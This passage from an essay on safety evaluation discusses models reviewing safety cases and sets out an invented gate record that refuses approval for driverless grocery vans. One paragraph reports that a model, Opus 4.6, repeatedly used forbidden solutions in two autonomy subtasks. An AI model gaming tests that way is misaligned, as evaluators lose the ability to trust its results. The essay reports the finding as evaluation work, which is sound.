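All four models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review could do well on all three and still miss a fault that would injure somebody. Planting known faults in the cases would test both models and human reviewers better, and researchers could repeat the test hundreds of times on a model at little cost.

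Anthropic already uses its own models to check its evidence. In February, Claude compared results across the company's autonomy tests and found that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two subtasks. Staff had found the same problem in the previous model by reading transcripts. The August risk report includes a review by Claude, and Mowshowitz notes that the review raises a concern he also has about the company's argument.

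A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an outsider, since it may have the same blind spots as the model under review, and the developer writes its instructions. But a person can check each fault it reports, so a false alarm wastes only a little time. If the model finds nothing, the board should treat the safety case as it did before, at least until somebody has measured how often the model misses real faults.

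### A completed gate record

Most of the remedies fit on one page. In this invented record, the grocery van's team wants to remove the safety driver from ten vans.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Van hardware B, software release 6.1 |
| Operating domain | One suburb, by day, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 25 mph |
| Declared status | "Ready" (team lead, 1 July) |
| Date of criteria | 4 May, a week before the first test |
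| Testers | An outside laboratory, which chose the test days |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety, who doesn't report to the launch manager |
| Default | Refuse unless the van meets every criterion |

| Criterion | Pass mark | Result | Earlier attempts | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road driving with a safety driver | 30,000 miles, at least 3,000 of them in rain, with no takeover that prevented a crash | 30,000 miles, 3,600 in rain, no such takeover | One, on release 6.0, which failed after 11,400 miles | Yes |
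| Child dummy runs into the road 25 metres ahead | No contact in 300 runs | No contact | None | Yes |
| Closed lanes | Enters none of 200 | Entered none | One, on release 6.0, which entered 4 | Yes |
| Loss of the front camera in light rain | Stops in a safe place in 60 of 60 trials | 57 of 60; it stopped inside a junction three times | None | **No** |
| Emergency call to the control room | Staff move the van within two minutes in 20 of 20 drills | 20 of 20 | One, with 17 of 20, before extra training | Yes |

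| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused on 6 July. The safety drivers stay in the vans. |
| Alternative | The team asked for approval on dry days only. The head of safety declined because rain can start during a trip. |
| Dissent | The operations manager would approve. He expects one camera failure per 50,000 miles, rain for a tenth of the driving, and a bad stop in 3 of 60 failures, which makes one bad stop per 10 million miles. |
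| Answer to dissent | Rain may itself cause camera failures, in which case bad stops will be more frequent than that. |
| Open defeater | Low sun might blind the camera and cause the same fault. The laboratory will test this by 20 July. |
| Waiver | Gas repairs prevented tests at one junction. No driverless van may use it. The waiver expires on 31 August. |
| Conditions for returning | A repair, then 60 safe stops in 60 trials. The laboratory decides which other tests to repeat and whether the road miles still count. |
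| Prediction to score | In the next 10,000 miles of rain, the operations manager expects no camera failures and the head of safety expects at least one. They will check on 15 October. |

The operations manager may be right. A refused van can still provide evidence about this because it keeps making deliveries with a safety driver aboard. If no camera fails in the rain by October, the head of safety will have some reason to set an easier criterion for a later release. Release 6.1 still fails with 57 out of 60, because everyone agreed in May that it needed 60.
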